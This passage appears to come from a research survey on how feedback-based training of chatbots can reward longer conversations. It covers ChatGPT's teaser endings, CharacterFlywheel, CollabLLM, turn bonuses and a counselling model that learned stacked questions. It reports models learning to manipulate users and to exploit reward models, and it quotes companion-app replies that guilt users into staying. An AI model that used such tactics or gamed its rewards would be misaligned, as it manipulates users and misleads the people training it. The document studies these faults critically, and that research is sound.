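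Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to win the approval of simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the users who rewarded manipulation, even when only 2% of users did.

### From user behavior to rater comparisons

The Chai experiments confirm that scoring one reply at a time is enough to lengthen whole conversations. A reward model trained on comparisons could have the same effect if the replies that annotators prefer are also the ones that users answer. Chai's data cannot show whether they are, because no annotator compared the replies.

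*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compared two replies and chose the more engaging one, and a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these choices supplied the main reward. Separate classifiers predicted what users would do, including whether they would write again within ten minutes. In a small study, the score for writing again correlated highly with the preference model's score, and the two scores gave similar results when used to compare versions of the chatbot.

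The agreement is less surprising given that the annotators were told to judge how engaging each reply was. Annotators who judge helpfulness might choose differently. Still, the result shows that ordinary comparisons can introduce an incentive to prolong conversations if annotators are told to judge engagement.

Meta tested new versions on live users for seven days at a time. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased both the share of people using the characters and how much those people used them. The largest increases were 8.8% and 19.4%, respectively. The paper does not specify whether the second measure counts messages, minutes or something else, so that measure is not directly comparable with Chai's conversation length. Some of the gains came from other changes, such as letting characters send pictures.

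Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, compared with the usual 50% to 65%, but use per person fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now aim to keep this win rate below 65%.

Meta also decided against using the classifiers of user behavior as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, because they depended heavily on the mood of earlier turns instead of the quality of the latest reply. The classifiers trained on thumbs-up reactions also favored wordy answers over clarifying questions, since users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a question but often gave one to the answer that followed. Another problem was that users tended to react at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common, much as Han and colleagues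 found with hearts. Meta used the continuation and thumbs-up scores only to help select examples for supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate chosen replies.

The preference model also gave systematically lower scores to replies in longer conversations, a real example of the undetermined offsets described in the previous section. Since Meta trained on one reply at a time, the offset did not directly reward shorter conversations, but it distorted the choice of training prompts. When the researchers picked the prompts with the lowest average scores, expecting these to be the hardest, they got four times too many romantic role-plays. They switched to the prompts whose replies varied most in score, a measure that is unaffected by a constant offset for each conversation.

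## ChatGPT's teaser endings and the dispute over their cause

In early March 2026, ChatGPT users complained that it was ending answers by hinting at something it had left out. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* collected examples from a Reddit discussion of 7 March. An answer about a shaggy haircut ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make with wolf cuts", without naming it. Another offered to "reveal the one life changing hack you might have missed". Some users said that the promised information did not exist, or that ChatGPT never provided it.

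OpenAI did not answer MediaCat's request for comment. On 16 March, however, it announced in its *Model Release Notes* that GPT-5.3 Instant would use less "teaser-style phrasing" and a better tone in its follow-ups. OpenAI's examples included "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". It did not explain in the entry where the habit had come from.

GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default model on 5 May. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the model "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions", but the announcement gives no figures. Complaints continued on OpenAI's forum. In *Serious Report*, a high-school teacher objects that GPT-5.6 kept adding follow-up suggestions despite custom instructions ruling them out, though one complaint can't show how common the problem was.

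### Four ways a reply can add a turn

Complaints about "follow-ups" cover several kinds of ending. A reply can draw another message from the user in at least four ways, shown here in replies to someone who wants to cancel a flight.

| | Example | If the user doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | "Which airline are you flying with?" | The assistant can't give the right instructions |
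| Offer | "I can also draft a refund request." | The user still has a complete answer |
| Withheld content | "One common mistake can cost you the whole refund." | The user may miss something the answer should have included |
| Resistance to a goodbye | "You're leaving already?" | The user loses nothing |

A clarifying question can even save turns, if it prevents a wrong answer that the user would have to correct. Withholding content adds a turn by spreading over two replies what would have fitted in one. Length bias doesn't readily explain the withholding, because stating the mistake would usually take more words than hinting at it.

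Offers and withheld content can be hard to tell apart. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), published four days before the Reddit discussion, shows two models answering a question about the biggest baseball signing of the winter and its importance for the sport's future. GPT-5.3 Instant ends by offering to explain "why this offseason felt quieter than expected despite huge implications". The older GPT-5.2 Instant offers to say whether the signing helps competitive balance or "quietly undermines it". Both endings are worded as offers, but GPT-5.2 Instant's concerns something the user had more or less asked about. Milder hooks also seem to have existed before the complaints in March.

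### Feedback or a changed prompt

MediaCat suggested that ChatGPT might have learned its teaser endings from feedback. If people in testing had asked more follow-up questions after teasers, training could have made teasers more frequent. This would be the same incentive Chai created with its continuation labels, but MediaCat had no evidence that OpenAI trains on a similar signal.

Ordinary preference comparisons could have the same effect if annotators found replies with intriguing endings more engaging. The comparison ends with the reply, so annotators never learn whether the promised tip exists and would rate an empty promise as highly as a real one.

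The other explanation is a change to the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation, which users don't normally see. A new system prompt changes a model's behavior immediately, without training. OpenAI does adjust ChatGPT's tone this way. Its release notes for 22 January 2026 list a "Personality System Prompt Update" meant to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. The entry about teasers has no such label and no indication of whether OpenAI changed the prompt or the model.

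MediaCat also pointed to a commercial motive, since higher retention would make ChatGPT more attractive to advertisers. That motive doesn't show whether the teaser endings came from training or prompts, because a company could use either to increase retention.

### Runs without a system prompt

*Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues for the second explanation. Its author asked various GPT-5 models "How can I rake my yard?", a question that often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website. In 450 runs without a system prompt, no reply contained one. The author then put randomly selected AlpacaEval questions to eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, again without a system prompt, and found no teasers in 864 replies. GPT-5-mini, which was used to classify the replies, labeled three as engagement bait, but the author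 read them and disagreed with those labels.

Finding no teasers in 450 replies to the yard question means the true rate there was probably below 0.7%. The second set is weaker evidence about the model in OpenAI's note, because only 126 of the 864 replies came from GPT-5.3 Chat, the developer version of GPT-5.3 Instant. A teaser rate of 2% could easily have produced none in 126 replies. The post does not mention checking for teasers that GPT-5-mini missed. It also has no matching runs with ChatGPT's system prompt, so the contrast with the website depends on the author's own use and other people's reports.

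The test separately counted plain offers to do related work, which were common in some models:

| Model | Replies | Replies with a plain offer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 6.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 126 | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 70.6% |

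The models had no system prompt, and the largest differences between them are far too big to come from the choice of questions. The differences must therefore come from how the companies built and trained the models. A reward model could be the cause, but a model could also pick up the habit by imitating example replies that end with an offer.

The count of zero teasers depends on how the test defined a teaser. OpenAI's note gives "If you want…" as an example of teaser-style phrasing, and many plain offers begin that way. Some of the replies in the table might have counted as teasers under OpenAI's broader description.

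The post also argues from timing. Teasers seemed to appear in several GPT-5 models at once. The author could still produce them on 16 March but not on 17 March, when they seemed to be gone from all the models. Changing a single prompt could remove them overnight, while retraining several models would normally take longer. TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* also describes the reduction as covering both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3, although OpenAI's note names only GPT-5.3 Instant.

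The evidence that the teasers started suddenly is weaker than the evidence that they ended suddenly. The author dated the start from when people began tweeting about teasers, and calls this "pretty speculative". OpenAI had released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 5 March, and on 11 March it moved conversations that had used GPT-5.1 to the newer models. Many people therefore started using a new model within about a week, which could make a behavior learned in training look like an overnight change.

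### Habits that appear only under a prompt

The author concedes that some "latent property" from reinforcement learning may have made teasers easy to trigger by accident. For example, a prompt that asked only for a livelier tone might produce teasers in a model whose training had favored them, but not in others.

*Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* describes how a model that always trains with the same system prompt may learn a behavior only for conversations that begin with that prompt. If OpenAI trained its models with ChatGPT's system prompt, a learned habit of ending with teasers could disappear when someone removed the prompt.

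OpenAI has documented a case that involved both a prompt and a training reward. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which had its own system prompt, accounted for 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the prompt seemed to be responsible.

The prompt was only part of the cause. OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs for the same tasks that did not. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature versions higher in 76.2% of the datasets. As mentions rose during training with the Nerdy prompt, they also rose by nearly the same proportion without it. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

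GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause of the goblin mentions, so the company added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool, to curb them. A prompt can therefore suppress a habit that came from training, so the fact that the teasers ended quickly doesn't prove that a prompt caused them.

Early explanations can also change. ChatGPT became excessively flattering in April 2025. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who blamed a system message with unintended effects. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* summarizes OpenAI's later, different explanation that a new reward signal had weakened the influence of other reward models that had limited flattery.

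The goblin case also offers some support for the LessWrong argument. The trained habit in that case appeared even in replies without the prompt, and the same might have happened with teasers if training had rewarded them strongly. None of the 450 replies to a question that often triggered teasers contained one, which counts against a general habit. A change of prompt remains the simplest explanation for the timing, but the test can't show whether training had already made teasers more likely once the prompt changed.

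### The comparison that would decide

Removing the prompt separates only one of the possible causes from the rest. Telling the others apart requires a second model, such as an earlier version from before the training under suspicion. Each cause predicts a different pattern:

| Cause | Affected model, no prompt | Affected model, ChatGPT's prompt | Earlier model, ChatGPT's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
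| The prompt alone | No teasers | Teasers | Teasers |
| Training, whatever the prompt | Teasers | Teasers | No teasers |
| Training that needs the prompt | No teasers | Teasers | No teasers |

The LessWrong runs fill in the first column, and their results count against the second row. The last column would distinguish the first row from the third. OpenAI could run this comparison with its stored models and the prompt from early March. An outsider with a reliable copy of that prompt could test it on other companies' models. If those models also produced teasers, that would suggest the prompt alone was enough to cause them.

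If training contributed to the teasers, OpenAI could look for the source as it did with the goblins, by checking whether any reward scored replies with teasers higher than replies to the same question without them. It could also test whether the preference came from people by having annotators compare answers that are identical except for ending with a teaser, a plain offer or neither.

### Replies to a goodbye

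Better evidence that withheld content works comes from companion apps. De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three collections, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share rose above 50% among the longest.

In the audit mentioned earlier, researchers sent 200 goodbyes to each of six apps, and two of the researchers coded the replies for emotional manipulation.

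| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average share of manipulative replies was 37.4% for the five apps other than Flourish, a wellness app, and about 31% for all six. The abstract of the 2025 working paper gives 43%, which doesn't match these counts. The most common tactic, used in 34% of the manipulative replies, was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. In 21% the chatbot implied that leaving would hurt it, and in 16% it hinted at something the user would miss out on by leaving. Some replies described the chatbot grabbing the user's arm.

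The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 adults. Each participant chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye as instructed, and received one of six replies at random. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Chatbot says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
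| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Chatbot demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Chatbot grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

The last reply, the one most like ChatGPT's teasers, had by far the largest effect. In a sample of conversations that continued, everyone who had received this reply showed curiosity. Anger accounted for part of the extra messages under all five tactics but not for the extra time, which is consistent with people sending short, irritated answers. In a later summary, De Freitas and colleagues write that curiosity drew people in less when they saw the reply as an attempt to manipulate them.

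People who sent more messages had not always decided to stay. In the sampled conversations, about 75% of participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot.

The participants were paid, and they said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have been easier to keep in the conversation than someone who needed to leave. They were also chatting with a companion chatbot, and someone asking how to rake a yard may react differently to a hint.

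The audit does not show why some apps produced manipulative replies. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the apps' aims matter, since Flourish focuses on wellness and produced none. But the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and a character written as a possessive partner might beg anyone to stay, however the underlying model was trained. Chai, whose developer said in 2023 that it rewarded replies that kept users talking, had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that produced any.

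## Assistants trained on simulated conversations

Training on one reply at a time can also produce too few turns. As Lang and colleagues argued, an annotator who sees only a clarifying question can't tell what it will lead to, and may prefer a confident guess. Several research groups have therefore trained assistants on longer conversations with a user simulator. The reward for a question can then reflect the answer it leads to, but the number of turns also becomes part of the training signal.

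### Why a good question can score badly

Suppose a user asks how to cancel a flight but doesn't name the airline, and the assistant's best guess is right half the time. A reward model trained on single replies gives the guess 0.7, because it looks complete, and gives asking which airline 0.3. Scoring the whole conversation could instead give 1 point if the user ends up with the right instructions and subtract 0.1 for each assistant message.

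| First reply | Score for the reply | What happens next | Average score for the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the airline | 0.7 | The user follows the instructions, which are right half the time | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Ask which airline | 0.3 | The user answers and gets the right instructions | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

Single-reply training favors the guess, although the question serves the user twice as well. But if the user notices a wrong guess and gets the right instructions in the next message, guessing averages 0.85 and beats asking. Asking is better when a wrong answer would have serious consequences or be hard to notice.

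Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that language models rarely ask clarifying questions because of how preference data is ordinarily labeled. They instead labeled replies by their outcome one exchange later. For each factual question, they simulated several users who meant different things by it. When the model asked a clarifying question, each user answered it, and the model then gave a final answer. If two of four users mean American football and two mean soccer, a direct answer about one sport satisfies two of them, but asking which sport they mean can lead to answers that satisfy all four.

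When a question and a direct answer satisfy equally many users, the direct answer is preferred. This tie rule works like a very small penalty per turn. Compared with standard labels, the new labels improved a measure of answer accuracy by 4% to 5% on three base models. They also made models about 3% more accurate at deciding whether to ask a question.

### How CollabLLM gives credit for later turns

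Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the idea to longer tasks. Their training method scores a reply by simulating what might follow it:

1. The assistant writes a candidate reply to the conversation so far.
2. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a hidden goal, such as a document the user wants to end up with, and the conversation continues for up to two more turns.
3. A formula scores the resulting conversation.
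4. The method repeats the simulation three times and gives the average score to the candidate reply.

Training with PPO or DPO then favors replies with higher averages. For a conversation t and a user's goal g, the formula is:

R\*(t | g) = task success − min[ λ · tokens(t), 1 ] + judge's score

Task success is measured by comparing the final result with a reference, for example by running tests on a program. The token penalty counts the tokens the user reads and writes. A judge model adds a score between 0 and 1 for qualities such as engagement.

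The penalty depends on the amount of text, so it can favor conversations with more turns. Wu and colleagues set the penalty per token, λ, at 0.0005 for programming and mathematics. At that rate, the 400-token reply about canceling a flight would incur a penalty of 0.20, and the four 60-token replies would incur 0.12 plus a little for the user's extra messages. The penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens. For documents, which vary more in length, λ was 0.0001 and the limit was 10,000 tokens.

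The judge's score can also favor questions. Under the published instructions for rating interactivity, an assistant gets the top mark if it "asks all relevant questions". Whether training adds useful or needless questions therefore depends on the balance between the three parts of the formula.

In one programming example, a user wanted a function to split a text file into words. One reply supplied a program with extra steps the user hadn't requested, and another asked about the user's preferences. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the program. Both replies scored zero on task success, because the program was wrong and the question contained no program. Only the score that included simulated future turns clearly favored the question.

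### Less text, but an unknown number of turns

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on three kinds of task and tested it with simulated users. They compared it with the untrained model and with the same model prompted to ask questions. The table gives the results for their online DPO version and the amount of assistant text per conversation.

| | Untrained | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
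| Similarity to the target document (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Document editing, tokens | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |
| Programming tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Programming, tokens | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,310 |
| Mathematics answers correct | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Mathematics, tokens | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

The trained model did better on every task while using less text. It may have finished in fewer turns or written shorter messages over the same number of turns, and these results don't show which. The judge's interactivity scores also rose, from 46 to 92 out of 100 for document editing, but this is weaker evidence of improvement because training had rewarded a similar score.

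The trained model also asked more needless questions. Wu and colleagues took a version trained only on programming and tested it on questions about short texts, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training. But it also asked about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. If failing to ask about an ambiguous question and asking about a clear one count as equally bad, the trained model chooses correctly more often only when at least a third of the questions are ambiguous.

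The simulated user may have contributed to this. It was instructed to make "vague or incomplete demands" early in the conversation, so training probably rewarded clarifying questions more often than it would have with users who state their request clearly.

In a study, 201 paid participants wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. CollabLLM users were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than users of the untrained model, and they spent 15.6% less time than users of the prompted model. One participant said the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over". A CollabLLM user complained of having to repeat information, which is a milder form of the same fault.

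Everyone in the study had to complete at least eight turns. The time savings are therefore good evidence that the trained assistant was quicker to work with, but the study could not show whether people would have chosen to finish in fewer turns.

### Simulated users who behave like real ones

In the CollabLLM experiments, the trained assistant improved against the simulator it had trained with. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether such improvements carry over to people. They trained copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant with the same algorithm and judge models, changing only the simulated user:

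- A language model with instructions to play a user, adapted from the CollabLLM prompt.
- The same model, but with each conversation opening with a real user's message.
- The same again, with varied personas such as an impatient user or one who makes typing errors.
- A model fine-tuned on what real users wrote in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with ChatGPT models.

They also trained an assistant without a simulator, by scoring single replies it wrote to real WildChat conversations. The next table compares the assistants on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. Model judges decide how well each reply meets a checklist.

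| Training | Win rate against the untrained assistant | Win rate of single-reply training against it |
|---|---|---|
| Role-played user | 55.4% | 63.0% |
| Role-played user, real opening | 59.9% | 57.3% |
| Role-played user, real opening and personas | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Fine-tuned user | 68.4% | 49.3% |
| Single replies, no simulator | 67.9% | n/a |

Only the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user matched the one trained on single replies. Suh and colleagues point out that WildBench favors single-reply training because it tests one reply to a real conversation, which is what that training practices. A question earns no credit on WildBench for improving a later answer.

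In a further test, each assistant held whole conversations with each simulated user. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user outscored the one trained on single replies with every user, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. The best assistant trained with role-played users scored 4.1 points below the single-reply assistant with a fine-tuned user that no assistant had trained with. Practicing whole conversations was not enough to beat single-reply training, because an assistant can learn habits that work only with an unusually cooperative user.

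Human participants agreed with the model judges about which simulated user was better for training. In a study with 283 participants, the assistant trained with the basic role-played user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1%. The study did not include the assistant trained on single replies, so the evidence on whether simulation beats single-reply training comes only from model judges.

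Longer replies may explain part of the preference. Some participants praised the winning assistant for being comprehensive, and it tended to lose when they wanted something brief.

### When the simulated user leaves

The role-played users were also unrealistic in how rarely they ended conversations. Their instructions included a signal for doing so, but Suh and colleagues found that the users almost never gave it. Conversations therefore tended to run to the five-turn limit, whatever the assistant did.

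A per-turn penalty may not discourage extra questions when the simulated user never leaves. If every conversation lasts five turns, a penalty of 0.1 per turn subtracts 0.5 from each score, and the deduction cancels when GRPO compares the scores. Training therefore favors asking four questions before answering if each one improves the final answer even slightly, though a real user might give up after two.

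A simulated user who leaves too soon creates the opposite incentive. In the airline example, asking is worth 0.8 if the user answers, but −0.1 if the user leaves first. Guessing is worth 0.4 either way. If the simulated user leaves after more than 44% of questions, guessing earns more, even if real users would nearly always answer. Cutting off the simulation early has a similar effect. Suh and colleagues warn that an assistant trained on only one or two simulated future turns may not learn to ask questions that help later.

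Fine-tuned user simulators end conversations more realistically, but they can end them too early. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, describe an earlier fine-tuned simulator that ended a conversation before telling the assistant everything the task required. They trained a new one, UserLM-2.0, with a reward of 0.2 for ending the conversation after covering every requirement, −0.2 for ending it before that and 0 for not ending it. Other rewards measured how completely the simulator conveyed the task and, using a classifier, how natural its messages were.

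When the classifier used to train the simulator stayed fixed, the simulator learned within 75 steps to satisfy it by writing much longer messages over fewer turns. Gul and colleagues therefore retrained the classifier every 25 steps.

A conversation counted as usable if it ended properly, conveyed at least 80% of the requirements and passed checks on quality and naturalness. By these criteria, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were usable, compared with 14.1% for the fine-tuned user from Suh and colleagues' study. Having to cover every requirement before leaving is also a demanding condition, because real users sometimes give up on an assistant that isn't helping. If a simulated user never leaves early, the assistant gets no signal that it is wasting the user's time.

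### A bonus for every extra turn

A developer who thinks an assistant stops too early could simply reward it for taking more turns. He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *FrameThinker*, tried this with a model that answers questions about long videos. Each turn was a step in the analysis, such as requesting frames from part of the video, and no user was involved. A correct answer earned 1 point, and the bonus for T turns was:

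bonus = 0.2 × (T − 1), up to a maximum of 0.6

In one version, the model received the bonus whether or not its answer was correct. The average number of turns rose to more than three, then dropped abruptly around training step 270. By then the model had stopped reasoning, and it ended its analyses with random answers. In another version, the model received the bonus only for correct answers, but training collapsed sooner, around step 170.

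The bonus could offset a large loss of accuracy. A model that answers at once and is right 60% of the time earns an average reward of 0.6. With the unconditional bonus, a model that takes four turns and is never right earns the same. With the conditional bonus, a correct answer after four turns earns 1.6, so a model that takes four turns needs only 37.5% accuracy to average 0.6.

He and colleagues conclude that the model prioritized taking more turns over coherent reasoning. This explanation fits the initial rise better than the collapse, since a model that takes few turns and guesses earns little from either part of the reward. They also left out the KL penalty, which might have kept the model closer to its original, coherent text. The experiment is good evidence that a turn bonus can destabilize training, but it doesn't show how an assistant would treat a person under the same reward.

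### Charges for questions

Most of the 2026 work penalizes questions instead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes simulated medical tasks in which each question reduces the agent's reward by 0.03. If the agent asks three questions and its final decision is worth 0.90, it receives 0.81. Another question increases the expected reward only if it is expected to improve the decision by more than 0.03.

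A fixed price is hard to choose, because the developer cannot tell in advance how many questions it will lead to. Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, set a budget for the average number of questions and let training find the price. After each batch, the price changes as follows, with a minimum of zero:

new price = old price + 0.1 × (average questions asked − budget)

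With a budget of 0.75 questions per task and an average of 1.25, the penalty on questions rises by 0.05 and keeps rising until the assistant asks fewer. The budget counts individual questions, so putting three into one message doesn't lower the count. A budget that counted only turns would have encouraged the stacked questions that appear in the counselling model in the next section.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter programming model on tasks with ambiguous, contradictory or missing requirements, then tested it on 417 others. The table gives the average share of program tests passed in each of two training runs.

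| Budget per task | Questions asked per task | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 68.3% and 71.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.72 to 0.78 | 74.8% and 76.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.86 in the better run | 76.4% and 77.8% |

With a budget of 0.75, the model asked fewer questions than before and wrote better programs. With budgets of 0 and 0.25 it did worse than the untrained model, and budgets above 1 didn't improve it further. Some of the gain came from better programming, since scores also rose in runs where the budget was too large to have any effect. Every task had a flaw in its requirements, so the test doesn't show whether the model would stop asking when a request was clear.

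Other methods try to distinguish useful questions from useless ones. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) rewards questions that bring out new information and penalizes those that waste a turn by making no progress. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) also rewards the information a question yields, but adds a term that depends on whether the request was ambiguous. Without such a term, an assistant could earn credit for collecting details it didn't need. But someone has to label the ambiguous requests, which is easier for a benchmark than for everyday conversation.

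Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, base a reward on the simulated user's next message. They score the agent's latest work +1 if the user confirms something, closes the conversation or supplies requested information, and −1 if the user objects, changes the goal or asks for clarification. The method compares each reaction only with reactions at the same point in other attempts at the task. An extra turn, such as one created by asking for one thing at a time, therefore adds no reward if all the attempts get the same response at that point. Adding this signal to a reward for completing the task raised average success on customer-service benchmarks from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Most of the improvement came from telecom tasks.

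Evaluations have also begun to account for the drawbacks of asking questions. *Ask When It Pays* (2026) reduces a navigation agent's score for every question it asks, including repeats. The benchmark in *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) includes a measure of how often an assistant keeps asking questions until it is forced to give a final answer.

### Preferences between conversations of unequal length

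Developers can also apply DPO to whole conversations, but the sum over tokens that complicates single replies then includes every assistant message. Suppose one conversation has two 100-token replies and another has five. With the 2% change per token and β of 0.1 from the earlier example, the implicit reward rises by 0.4 for the shorter conversation and 1.0 for the longer one.

Like SimPO, *REFA* (2024) averages a single reply's log-probability over its tokens. Averaging over all the assistant's tokens in a conversation would make two conversations of different lengths comparable, but it would not remove any preference for longer conversations from the labels.

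## A counselling model that learned to end on questions

A reward can encourage an assistant to ask too many questions even if nobody designed it to count questions or turns. In October 2026, Baldo and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Sword Health, reported this in the counselling model whose replies increasingly opened with "Okay". Its reward model had learned from about 30,000 comparisons based on psychologists' annotations.

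The policy was a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, already fine-tuned for clinical appropriateness. Each of the 200 training steps used 32 conversations from a private collection of 10,000, with 16 candidate replies to each.

### Longer replies and stacked questions

The policy trained on the reward model alone wrote longer replies that often asked several questions at once or ended with a choice between two options. In one published example, a patient says that conversations with an old friend "aren't the same anymore". This policy's reply is about 160 words long and mostly reinterprets what the patient said. A policy trained with the penalties described below answers in 34 words and asks what the patient misses most.

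In another example, a patient under stress says that praying is all they can do. The reply lists the patient's worries, asks if there is anything else to talk about, and adds "or would you like to just keep going with this?" *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) calls such questions engagement maintenance and distinguishes them from questions that clarify a request and questions that prompt the user to think. In four collections of conversations, only 17% to 28% of the assistants' questions were of the last kind.

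Baldo and colleagues used a judge model to check the trained policy's replies in 1,000 new conversations for 20 unwanted habits, including stacked questions and either/or choices. Over 90% of the replies had at least one of these habits, and the average reply had more than four, almost three times as many as at the start of training.

The reward score rose throughout, while the score on an outside benchmark, MindEval, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) designed MindEval with clinical psychologists. In it, one language model plays a patient, and another rates the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria.

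### Penalties written during training

To stop the decline, Baldo and colleagues added penalties that a language model writes while the policy is training. They call the method Dynalize. It works as follows:

1. Every five steps, a large model called the proposer reads 32 recent replies, two from each of 16 groups. It sees their scores and whether each one beat its group's average.
2. The proposer looks for a flaw that the higher-scoring replies share and describes it in a sentence or two. It must find examples in at least two groups.
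3. A further check discards the proposal if an existing penalty already covers it. At most one new penalty takes effect each time.
4. A smaller judge model checks every new reply against all the active penalties. A penalty lapses when no reply in a batch triggers it.

The reward for a reply y to a conversation x is then:

reward(x, y) = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of active penalties triggered

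Suppose one reply scores 1.3 but restates the patient's words at length, stacks two questions and offers an either/or choice. With a penalty of 0.5 for each habit, its reward is 1.3 − 1.5 = −0.2. A plainer reply that scores 0.6 and triggers no penalties now wins. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.5 corresponds to a 62–38 preference, so one penalty cancels a preference of that size.

Unlike a fixed length penalty, this method doesn't penalize a long reply unless it contains a listed habit. But the penalty for a habit is the same however common the habit is in other conversations, because the judge is given only one reply and its conversation.

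A penalty also stops working once every reply has the habit, because training compares replies within a group. If all 16 replies stack questions, the penalty lowers each score and the group average by 0.5, so the relative scores don't change. If only 15 do, the remaining reply gains 0.47 relative to the average, and the others lose 0.03. The proposer therefore has to catch a habit while some replies still lack it.

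However, it can't catch one before it appears. The penalty for stacked questions came at step 37, and the one for either/or choices came at step 97. *RubricArmor* (2026) criticizes grading criteria written during training because they adapt only to behavior the policy has already produced. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge the same limit.

A precedent was *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025), which describes a research assistant trained on criteria that a language model keeps revising. Some criteria penalized bad behavior, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate. The criteria in *DR Tulu* were the main measure of quality, whereas Baldo and colleagues used the preference model for that and the written criteria only for deductions.

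The proposer's instructions gave "length inflation, stacking multiple questions, formulaic openers and closers" as typical patterns to look for, so the fact that it listed stacked questions is weaker evidence than if it had found them unprompted. The examples show that the habit was real, but a proposer with different instructions might have focused more on other flaws.

### What the penalties improved

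With the penalties, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The average reward model score late in training was slightly lower, at 0.92 compared with 1.00. The next table gives the benchmark scores by criterion, with late scores averaged over checkpoints from steps 150 to 200.

| Criterion | Reward model alone, best checkpoint | Reward model alone, late | With penalties, late |
|---|---|---|---|
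| Clinical accuracy | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| Ethical conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | 4.32 |
| Understanding the patient | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
| Therapeutic relationship | 3.76 | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| Natural communication | 3.29 | 2.52 | 3.66 |
| Average | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |

Natural communication, which covers faults such as repetition and formulaic replies, accounts for about half of the decline under the reward model alone and half of the penalized policy's late advantage. The penalties slowed the decline from the peak but did not eliminate it. Chance could explain part of the difference, since there was only one counselling run of each kind.

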